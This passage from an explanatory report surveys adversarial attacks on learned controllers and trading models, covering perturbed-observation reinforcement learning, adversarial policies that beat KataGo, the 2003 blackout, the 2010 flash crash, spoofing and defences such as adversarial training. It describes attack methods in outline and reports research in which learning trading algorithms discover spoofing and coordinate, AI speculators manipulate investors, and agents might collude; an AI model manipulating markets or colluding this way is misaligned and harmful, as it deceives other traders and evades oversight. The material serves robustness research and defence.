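Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out a formal version of the problem. The system is in a true state *s*, but the policy sees a false state *ŝ* from a permitted set *B*(*s*), such as all readings within ε of the true ones. The policy π chooses its action from the false state, while the true state determines what happens next. The worst-case value of a policy, meaning the total future reward it can still expect, satisfies

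$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

Here *p* is the probability that action *a* moves the system from *s* to *s*′, *R* is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The false state appears only inside π. Because the value on the right already includes future perturbations, the worst perturbation now may leave the immediate reward unchanged but move the system to a state where later perturbations can do more harm.

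In an ordinary problem of this type, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is not always true when observations are perturbed. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without perturbations gets no reward, because false observations make all its actions wrong. A policy that acts at random does better because it ignores the observations. In some cases no policy is best from every state, so a designer would have to decide which operating conditions matter most.

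They also bounded the damage. Let *D* be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause (the total variation distance), and let *R*max be the largest reward or penalty in one step. The loss in value is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D.$$

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × *R*max × *D*. The total reward lies between −100 and +100 times *R*max, so no loss can exceed 200 times *R*max. The bound is therefore tighter than this limit only if *D* is below about 1%. For a deterministic policy that picks from a list of actions, *D* is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if no perturbation changes any action. Its practical value was that it suggested a training penalty for policies whose actions change a lot when their observations change a little.

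The theory assumes that the perturbation depends only on the current state and follows a fixed rule, whereas a real attacker could change tactics. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), keeps the framework but alternately trains the policy and a learned adversary.

### What false readings did to simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested policies that make simulated robots walk or hop. The table shows average total rewards for standard policies and for policies trained with the penalty. The perturbation limit was 0.05 for Walker and 0.075 for the other two, in normalized units.

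| Robot | Standard, true readings | Standard, random changes | Standard, strongest perturbation | With penalty, true readings | With penalty, strongest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The standard policies lost between 77% and 83% of their reward under the strongest perturbation and at most 8% under random changes. Walker has only 17 inputs, so the factor of √*n* in the linear account is about 4, which seems too small to explain the gap. The feedback loop probably explains much of the rest, because a robot that loses its balance has to recover from a worse position, and a fall ends the run.

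The Walker result also depended heavily on the method used to find perturbations. An older method lowered the reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, so testing with that method alone would have made the policy look robust.

Adding perturbed runs to the training data had worked well for the voltage-stability classifier but mostly failed here. When half of the training steps were perturbed, the Hopper policy earned a reward of only 174, even with true readings. A policy attacked from the start of training may never learn the task well enough for robustness to matter. The penalty avoided this problem, though the Hopper policy still lost two-thirds of its reward under the strongest perturbation.

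The closest match to the worked example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, which falls over without constant correction. The standard policy scored the maximum of 1,000 with true readings but 92 with perturbed ones. With one version of the penalty, the score stayed at 1,000 even when the readings were perturbed. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered the score from a perfect +21 to the worst possible, −21. All of these results come from white-box attacks, and none of the systems was a grid or a market.

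### A Go program that lost to a weak opponent

An opponent in the board game Go can only make legal moves, which change the actual board rather than falsify the program's view of it, much as real orders change an order book. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically against KataGo, an open-source program stronger than human players. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders, but it plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

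Most of these wins used a cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. People see the danger easily, and human experts learned to win this way without a computer's help. The attack also worked to some extent on other Go programs that the opponent had not trained against.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added hand-made ring positions to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original opponent. But a retrained opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions before each move (about 64 are enough for superhuman play). Another opponent, trained with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, exploited a different weakness, in which the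 program gave away two stones for no benefit. This opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions a move.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training the program and training its opponent for nine rounds. The final program beat the opponents from earlier rounds nearly every time, but the last opponent still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions a move. A newly trained opponent won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

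The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent, so the old network type cannot be the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which trains a program against copies of itself, because the copies share the same weaknesses and never exploit them.

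The Go results are strong evidence that a learned system can perform well on average and resist known attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. Go should have been an easy place to achieve robustness, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and the program already played far better than humans on average. But the opponents trained against an exact copy of the program, which they could query as often as they liked. Nobody outside a utility could normally do that with its controller, so the results don't show how likely an attack is.

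Later work hasn't overturned this. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two network types and cut the original opponent's success rate from 70% to 24% over 720 games that began from 24 ring positions. They did not retrain the opponent against the new network, the step that broke each defence in the tests by Tseng and colleagues. According to *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's interview with KataGo's developer, Go programs still struggle with ring-shaped groups.

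The pattern has also appeared in a Pokémon battle game. The best agent in *VGC-Bench* (2025) won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But opponents trained against that agent and three related ones won about 100% of their games after 3 million training steps.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, won a series against KataGo in July 2026. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), adds that Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin planned to protect that lead in the second game, so the result is better evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength than about how it handles ring-shaped groups.

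### Learned control of power grids

Load shedding shows why a grid controller must account for the state of the loop. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, simulated deliberately caused instabilities on a 14-bus grid. Disconnecting the load at one bus calmed one instability but made another worse. The usual approach, a fixed list of loads to disconnect, would shed the same loads in both cases.

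The researchers trained a neural network to read ten seconds of measurements and predict whether disconnecting a given load would stabilize the grid. It was right in 92% of 2,561 test cases, but a model that always predicted failure would have been right in 77%. It is more useful to know that about 95% of the network's recommendations would have worked, and that it found 68% of the loads that could have helped. They set it to be cautious because a wrong recommendation is much more dangerous than a missed opportunity.

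These are clean accuracies because, although the grid was unstable, the study did not perturb the network's inputs to mislead it. The network's robust accuracy could be much lower. The network also made one recommendation per case and left the decision to an operator or another program. A full closed-loop test would let a controller act repeatedly on perturbed readings and then measure how far voltages strayed and how many customers lost power.

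Justin and Paternain, cited by Tackett and colleagues, go further towards automatic control by combining a reinforcement-learning agent with a classifier to choose loads. Control-room staff are wary of such tools. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to take manual control among the conditions for accepting one. That condition is reasonable for a tool that plans maintenance, but it offers little protection against a voltage collapse that takes only seconds.

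### Learned trading policies

A trading policy also works in a loop, because what it buys now determines what it can sell later. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (2020), Faghan, Piazza and colleagues studied trading agents trained with deep Q-learning. This method, also used for the Pong player, estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers reported that perturbations applied after training could manipulate the performance of both benchmark and real-world agents.

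The Pong result can't be used to estimate a trading loss. A Pong player sees nearly everything that matters and can win every point, whereas a trading policy has a small advantage at best. A fair test would run the same policy over the same period with unchanged inputs, randomly changed inputs and adversarially changed inputs. It would also include trading costs, since a perturbation that only makes the policy trade more often can still lose money.

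Losses in a trading account often behave as if *a* were about 1, because past losses don't shrink or grow on their own. A perturbation that costs 0.1% of the account each day would then take about 22% of it over 250 trading days. The factor can rise above 1 if the policy's own orders move the prices it uses next, or if a loss forces it to sell. One firm's error can then start to affect the whole market.

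### Stability margins that can be calculated

A conventional controller follows a formula that engineers can analyse before switching it on. In the voltage example, suppose the controller removes a share *g* of the measured error at each step instead of a fixed 10%. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.05 − *g*. The loop is stable if this number is between −1 and 1, which means *g* must be between 0.05 and 2.05. If readings arrive one step late, the upper limit falls to 1. Even with that delay, a controller set to *g* = 0.1 could become half as strong or ten times as strong before reaching a limit of stability. Engineers call this allowance a stability margin.

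Conventional controllers also respond to false readings. The example controller moved the voltage by 0.02 p.u. when its readings were wrong by 0.01. But its designers can calculate this effect in advance for any constant sensor error, and can repeat the calculation for a changed grid. If losing a line raises the natural growth of errors from 5% to 12% a step, a controller with *g* = 0.1 is no longer stable, because errors are multiplied by 1.02 at each step.

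A neural network's *g* varies with its input. It may be close to 0.1 for ordinary readings, zero in one rare range, and 3 in another. Errors grow by 5% a step where *g* is zero, and nearly double and change direction at each step where it is 3. Ordinary tests may never include readings in either rare range, but a perturbation can move the readings there.

Zhang and colleagues used a penalty that discourages steep responses, but too strong a penalty would make the controller react too weakly. Below *g* = 0.05, the example becomes unstable even with perfect readings. One alternative is to have a conventional controller provide most of the control and limit the network to small corrections. If those corrections never exceed 0.001 p.u. per step, they can never shift the loop with a factor of 0.95 by more than 0.02 p.u., whatever input the network receives.

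## Recorded cases in which misleading inputs led to large failures

Wrong data contributed to the August 2003 blackout in North America, and a single false message in 2013 cut the value of American shares by more than $100 billion for a few minutes. There is no evidence that anyone used a computed perturbation to fool a learned model in these or the other grid and market failures described here. But they show how grids and markets turn a local error into a large one, and a learned model's mistake would spread through the same lines, relays and order books.

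### How a failure spreads across a grid

When a power line disconnects, the electricity it carried moves to other lines almost at once. Suppose four identical lines share a load equally, and each disconnects if it carries more than 100% of its rating. If each carries 74%, losing one raises the other three to 98.7%, and they stay connected. At 76%, the other three rise to 101.3% and all disconnect. In general, *n* such lines survive the loss of one only if each carries at most 1 − 1/*n* of its rating.

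When four power lines share a load equally, an error of two percentage points in the measured load is harmless if the lines are half full. Near 75% of capacity, the same error can hide the fact that losing one line would overload the other three and cause them to fail too. Power in a real grid doesn't divide equally, because the split depends on the electrical properties of every path, but grid operators apply the same test. They call a grid "N-1 secure" if it can lose any single line or generator without overloading the rest.

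The devices that disconnect lines can also spread the failure. A common type, the impedance relay, divides the voltage on a line by the current and trips if the result is too low. A short circuit might cut the voltage to 0.3 times normal and raise the current to 5 times normal, which gives 0.06. A heavily loaded line on a weakened grid might have a voltage of 0.9 times normal and a current of 1.5 times normal, which gives 0.6. If the relay is set to trip below 0.65, it disconnects this line even though it has no fault, and the remaining lines have to carry more power.

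An impedance relay is a very simple classifier with one calculated input and a fixed threshold. It works well in the conditions its designers expected but fails when several power lines are already out, even if its measurements are accurate and nobody has tampered with the system.

### The blackout of August 2003

About 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states lost power on 14 August 2003. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the American costs alone.

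The trouble began in northern Ohio, on the grid of a utility called FirstEnergy. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to warn of dangers there. Its main tool was a state estimator, a calculation that fits one consistent picture of the grid to thousands of readings. At about 12:15, the estimator's result had an unacceptably large mismatch because the software still listed an Indiana line as in service after it had gone out.

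To investigate the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the entry and had a good solution by 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. At 14:02 another line, in southern Ohio, touched a tree and disconnected. MISO's software didn't receive that change either. When staff noticed the missing trigger at about 14:40 and restored it, the estimator failed again. An operator then mistakenly said the line was in service, and an engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to solve the model on that assumption. The tools were fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

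The second line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. According to the Task Force, it mattered to the blackout only because its wrong status helped to disable the estimator. One wrong yes-or-no input therefore helped to put a large system out of action, but it was not the main cause of the blackout. The Task Force gives more weight to failures at FirstEnergy, where the alarm software stopped working at about 14:14. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the computers had failed. Meanwhile, the company was losing major lines to trees that it had not cut back far enough.

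It is also uncertain how much a working estimator would have helped. MISO had a correct analysis by 15:41, about 25 minutes before the cascade, and the blackout still happened. An earlier warning would have left more time, since FirstEnergy's grid stopped being N-1 secure at 15:05. But someone would still have had to act on it, and FirstEnergy's staff did not use the analysis tool they had.

The last chance to prevent the cascade ended at 16:05:57, when an overloaded line between two Ohio substations, Sammis and Star, disconnected. Power that had flowed through Ohio moved to other routes, and relays misidentified the surges as short circuits. Many of these relays served as slow backups meant to detect faults well beyond the end of their own line, so they responded to distant disturbances. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The cascade stopped where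 the disturbance had weakened with distance or reached stronger, more densely connected lines.

The state estimator was a physical calculation, and no learned model was involved. Wrong data made the estimator fail visibly, which served as a warning. A neural network given the same wrong line status would normally return an answer anyway, and that answer might look ordinary. Replacing slow physical calculations with fast learned ones, as the voltage-stability researchers hoped to do, would remove this warning unless something else checked the inputs.

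### How selling spreads through a market

Markets have a feedback loop of their own, because falling prices make some traders sell. Some have left standing instructions to sell below a certain price, some have borrowed money and must repay it, and some simply follow trends. Suppose an initial sale lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall causes further sales that lower it by another *b*%. The total fall, in per cent, is

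$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

The total fall is 2% when *b* = 0.5 and 10% when *b* = 0.9. If *b* reaches 1, prices keep falling until something else stops them. Here *b* plays the same role for falling prices as the factor *a* does for drifting voltages in the voltage loop.

The value of *b* depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can sell without moving the price much. Suppose *b* is 0.45, so that an initial fall of 1% grows to 1.8%. If half of the buyers then withdraw, every sale might move the price twice as far. The initial fall would then be 2%, *b* would be 0.9, and the total fall would be 20%, eleven times as large as before. Buyers tend to withdraw when prices move violently, so liquidity is often lowest when traders most need it.

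Buyers attracted by cheap shares also help stabilize a market, which helps explain why market crashes of this kind can reverse within minutes. A grid lacks this source of stability because an overloaded line does not attract spare capacity.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated. The CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their full findings to 30 September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the central passages in *The Flash Crash*.

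The findings centre on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

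Trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If other traders pass 1,000 contracts back and forth among themselves, a program set to sell 9% of volume will sell another 90, although no new buyer has appeared. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. If its program kept to the 9% target, the market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute, more than twice the day's average.

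Fast traders and other intermediaries bought at first, but they hold only small positions. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account in the E-mini market and found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other traders had to buy the rest. Some of them sold shares at the same time as they bought E-minis, which carried the fall into the share market. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

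The exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for some minutes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The exchange's automatic protection stopped all trading in the contract at once for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though this can't be proved. In 2003, the grid's automatic protection instead removed lines one after another, which made the failure larger.

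CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the attention on the fund. It said the fund's order was a genuine hedge that made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was trading. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, and the daily figure is misleading because the order should be compared with what the market could absorb in those 13 minutes. But CME's point that other traders were also anxious to sell is fair.

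Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between fast traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three previous days, although it did change for the slower market makers. A test of one fast trader's program on an ordinary day would therefore probably have found nothing wrong with it. The fund's selling program used a fixed rule, not a learned model, and worked as its users had specified.

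### The spoofing case against Navinder Sarao

Five years later, the American regulator CFTC (2015) filed a civil complaint accusing Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working in London, of also contributing to the conditions behind the crash by placing orders he never meant to fulfil.

American law calls this spoofing. It is illegal because other traders treat the order book as evidence of real supply and demand. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in the price, so the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. A specific ban on spoofing in futures markets took effect only in July 2011, after the crash. The court therefore found that Sarao had manipulated prices on the day of the crash, and its findings of spoofing begin in 2011.

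Sarao admitted the CFTC's allegations in a settlement that a federal court approved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his false orders on 6 May 2010 were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. Only 81 contracts changed hands. The court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million in all and banned him from trading. In a criminal case, he also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had already spent four months in a London jail when a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, citing his extraordinary cooperation with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

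How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still disputed. His false orders were a large part of the visible order book, and the CFTC links the imbalance they created to the loss of buyers. But the main set of orders was gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, five minutes before prices hit bottom, while the mutual fund was actually selling contracts worth $1.9 billion. Because Sarao settled, no trial tested the CFTC's claim. He probably made a fragile market more fragile, but the crash might have happened without him.

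This is the closest real equivalent here to the order-book experiments of Goldblum and colleagues. A trader deliberately put false information into data that other people's programs read, and did so for profit. But his orders were far larger than the 1% of the book used in those experiments, and it isn't clear from the public record whether any of the programs that reacted were learned models. People could also see the orders and draw the same wrong conclusion.

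The emphasis on intent may be hard to apply when an algorithm chooses the orders, because a prosecutor would have to work out whose intention counted. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas analysed a mathematical model of a trader who leaves decisions to a learning algorithm. The algorithm is not given spoofing as an option, yet under some conditions spoofing is the best strategy it can find, and two such algorithms can learn to coordinate. Using data from April 2023, the researchers found that these conditions held for every Nasdaq share they examined. They showed what would be optimal in a model, but did not observe a real algorithm spoofing.

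### False news in 2013 and 2025

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 150 points, or about 1% (Associated Press, 2013), and oil prices also dropped. The agency announced at 1:12 that the message was false, and prices recovered almost immediately.

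The broadcaster KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value. That figure is a brief price change multiplied by the number of shares in existence, so it greatly overstates what investors lost. Only those who sold in the few minutes before the correction lost money, and whoever bought from them gained the same amount. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* reports that the S&P 500 finished the day up 1.04%.

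Some traders blamed high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Programs were probably involved, given the speed of the fall, but none of these accounts identifies who sold first or what kind of program they used. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes the media researcher Tero Karppi on what will happen "when computation systems begin to analyze what spreads on Twitter" and trade on it faster than people can react. Karppi was warning about the future, and his comment doesn't establish that a learned model caused the fall in 2013.

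A similar event on 7 April 2025 seems to have begun as a mistake. American shares were falling because of new tariffs when a headline spread on social media that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. News organisations repeated it. The S&P 500, down more than 4% earlier that morning, was briefly up more than 3%. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain vanished within minutes. As in 2013, nobody has shown publicly that a learned model started the move.

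Two days later, the president announced a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, but not those on China. The false headline was close to what then happened, so it was reasonable for traders to take it seriously, and it would have been reasonable for a language model to do the same. Likewise, a model that reads "explosions at the White House" as bad news has interpreted the text correctly. Its mistake, if it trades, is relying on a single source, and training against altered wording would not correct that. Waiting for a second source would help, but a trader who waits loses most of the advantage of speed.

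### A car that followed false road markings

A driving test comes closer to a true adversarial example, though it falls outside energy and finance. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed a few small markings on the road in front of a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The system treated the markings as a lane boundary, and the car steered into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that the scenario was unrealistic because a driver can take over at any time.

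The test is relevant to sensors of every kind because the researchers changed the road rather than the numbers inside the computer. The false signal had to pass through a real camera and still cause a wrong action, which most tests on power-system models don't attempt. A human driver would probably have noticed the markings and ignored them. But specialists who had studied the car's software closely ran the test under controlled conditions, so it shows that such a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would occur on public roads. Tesla's reply holds only if a person is watching and has enough time to react, and the same limit applies in control rooms.

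### What traders' models might do together

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether a market could fail the way an image classifier does, with a tiny change in prices, accidental or deliberate, flipping a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person can see when a model has misread a photograph, but Hall points out that they could hardly tell an error in reading prices from a real but obscure pattern.

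One firm's error might cost only that firm money. Hall worries more about herding, in which many firms end up with similar models and make the same trades. Investors move money to whichever models perform best, so worse performers disappear and the market loses the variety that helps it absorb a shock. Hall calls this an intuition and accepts that a market of learned models could be as diverse as one of people.

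The arithmetic supports the worry. Let *N* firms each trade too much or too little by a typical amount *s*, and let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' errors. The typical size of the combined error is

$$s\sqrt{N\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}.$$

If 100 firms each make an error of 200 contracts and the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving a combined error of 2,000 contracts. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 6,600, and identical errors raise it to 20,000. In 2010, the intermediaries in the E-mini market never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. This suggests that even weakly correlated model errors could overwhelm the traders who normally smooth out small imbalances, although 6,000 wasn't a hard limit because lower prices bring in other buyers.

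Transfer can make errors correlated. Firms that buy their data, software or language models from the same few suppliers could share weaknesses, as the three networks of Nehemya and colleagues did. But nobody outside the firms knows how similar their models are, so any value of ρ is a guess.

Research in 2026 has moved on to models that plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents work by the finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, who find that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. These investors make *b* larger in the formula for falling prices. A speculator who can predict their trades can profit by triggering them. The AI systems could do this without anyone perturbing their inputs, so making each model robust to small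 changes would not remove the danger.

Hall's concerns have since widened. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, November 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. All of these warnings are about what could happen. In 2024 Hall said that nothing in the market at the time had prompted his speech. He understood that firms were using deep learning to look for trading signals, which they then put into simpler and more predictable programs.

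### Whether anyone has attacked an operating model

There seems to be no public record of anyone using a computed perturbation to mislead a learned model on an operating grid or at a trading firm. Incident databases add little evidence. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports, includes the 2010 flash crash, although the selling program at its centre followed a fixed rule rather than using a learned model. Counting entries in such a database would therefore give a poor estimate of attacks on learned models.

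MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a more specialised collection called ATLAS, which covers both real attacks and researchers' exercises. In one real fraud, two people in China used manipulated videos to pass a government face-recognition check and collected about $77 million through false tax invoices. They deceived the machine-learning model with a fake face rather than a finely calculated change to the input.

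This fits the argument that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that criminals want the working method that takes the least money and effort, and crude tricks usually work. The phishing pages described earlier come from this paper. A working system also surrounds its model with other checks, so the model is often not the easiest part to defeat. Attacks on grids also fit this argument. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of utilities in Ukraine and directly switched off power to about 225,000 customers, without needing to mislead a model.

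The argument is persuasive for phishing and fraud, where there are many attackers with little money each. It is weaker for a power grid, where the most likely serious attacker is a government with money, skill and years to prepare. It also rests partly on detected attacks, and crude attacks are easier to detect than subtle ones. Finally, it depends on costs, which can change. If utilities and exchanges block the easy methods while giving models more control, misleading a model could become the cheapest method left.

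How reassuring the lack of known cases is depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If 20 attacks had taken place and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about one in a million, so the lack of known cases would be excellent evidence of safety. If each had a 5% chance, that chance would be 36%, and the lack of known cases would mean very little.

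For grids and trading, the lower figure seems nearer the truth. In a successful attack, the perturbed input looks normal and the output looks like an ordinary mistake. Poor records at utilities would make it hard to tell an attack from a real mistake, and the pricing errors in Texas show that even faults nobody tries to hide can last for months. A trading firm that discovered an attack would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

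Attackers have also had few targets. They gain much less by fooling a forecast that staff read before making a decision than by fooling a controller that acts by itself, and the firms Hall described were still keeping neural networks away from the final order. Even if every successful attack were detected, a short record without one would be weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely. If the chance of a successful attack were 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of ten years without one. Those ten years would also be almost no guide to the eleventh if firms had meanwhile handed their models more decisions.

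## What adversarial training gains and where it stops

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. It has held up better under hostile testing than most other defences for neural networks. But the best image classifier trained this way gets about a quarter of perturbed pictures wrong on a simple ten-class task, and it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than the best standard models.

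### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed making the worst-case loss small instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

For each training example, the inner "max" in the formula finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer "min" then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss under that change. This adjustment may make a different change the worst one, so training repeats both steps for every batch of examples.

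Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner problem with a search that takes several small steps guided by the slope of the loss. To test the approximation, they started the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and it ended at a similar loss nearly every time. This is good evidence that the search rarely gets stuck on a poor answer, but a different kind of search could still find an input change that causes a higher loss.

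In tests on handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a simple one-step perturbation cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest perturbation tried. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was much harder. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean photographs and 45.8% on perturbed ones. With ordinary training, the same design scored 95.2% on clean photographs.

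Training against a weak search can make a network seem more robust than it is. When the perturbation limit was large enough, networks trained on one-step perturbations learned to recognise those particular perturbations and had no robustness against a multi-step search. Some small networks trained against the multi-step search gave the same answer for every input, although they could learn the ordinary task well. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every example is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

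### Why training costs more

An ordinary training step calculates the slopes of the loss once for each example. A ten-step search adds ten calculations before the parameters change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that such a training step takes 9 times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives a typical slowdown of more than 10 times and mentions variants that need much less computation, but Bartoldson and colleagues still used ten steps for their best network.

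The extra training time is tolerable for a small grid or credit model, where one hour becomes nine. It matters more to a firm that retrains a large model every night. Robust networks also tend to need more parameters and data, which increases the computation further.

### Why many other defences failed

Adversarial training is well regarded largely because rival defences failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were all said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples but leaves the model's errors in place.

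Suppose a control centre rounds every voltage to the nearest 0.01 p.u. before a classifier reads it. A tiny change in a voltage usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope of the classifier's output with respect to the original voltage is zero almost everywhere. A search that follows slopes then has no direction to follow, so it finds no errors and the model appears robust. But the classifier still gives the same wrong answers to the same rounded voltages, and a search that doesn't rely on slopes can find them.

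Athalye and colleagues tested the seven defences in ways that accounted for masking. Six failed completely, with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh fell to 55%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two that didn't rely on masking, kept an accuracy of 47%.

Some signs of masking are visible in published results. Accuracy should keep falling as the perturbation limit rises and reach zero when there is no limit, because an attacker could then replace the input entirely. If it doesn't, that is a sign of masking. Other signs are random changes that cause errors a guided search misses, and a black-box test that does more damage than a white-box one. The LSTM in the order-book experiments by Goldblum and colleagues showed a related sign.

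A good test therefore has to be adaptive, meaning that the tester designs it for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned every existing attack against existing defences, so an old attack may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Researchers took this advice, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

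In many cases, the original researchers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. In others, their search maximised a quantity that didn't reliably indicate whether the model was wrong, so even a perfect search could have failed to find a successful attack. Several teams had combined their idea with adversarial training and produced a network less robust than adversarial training alone would have. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they didn't choose defences for being weak, and every team that replied accepted the findings.

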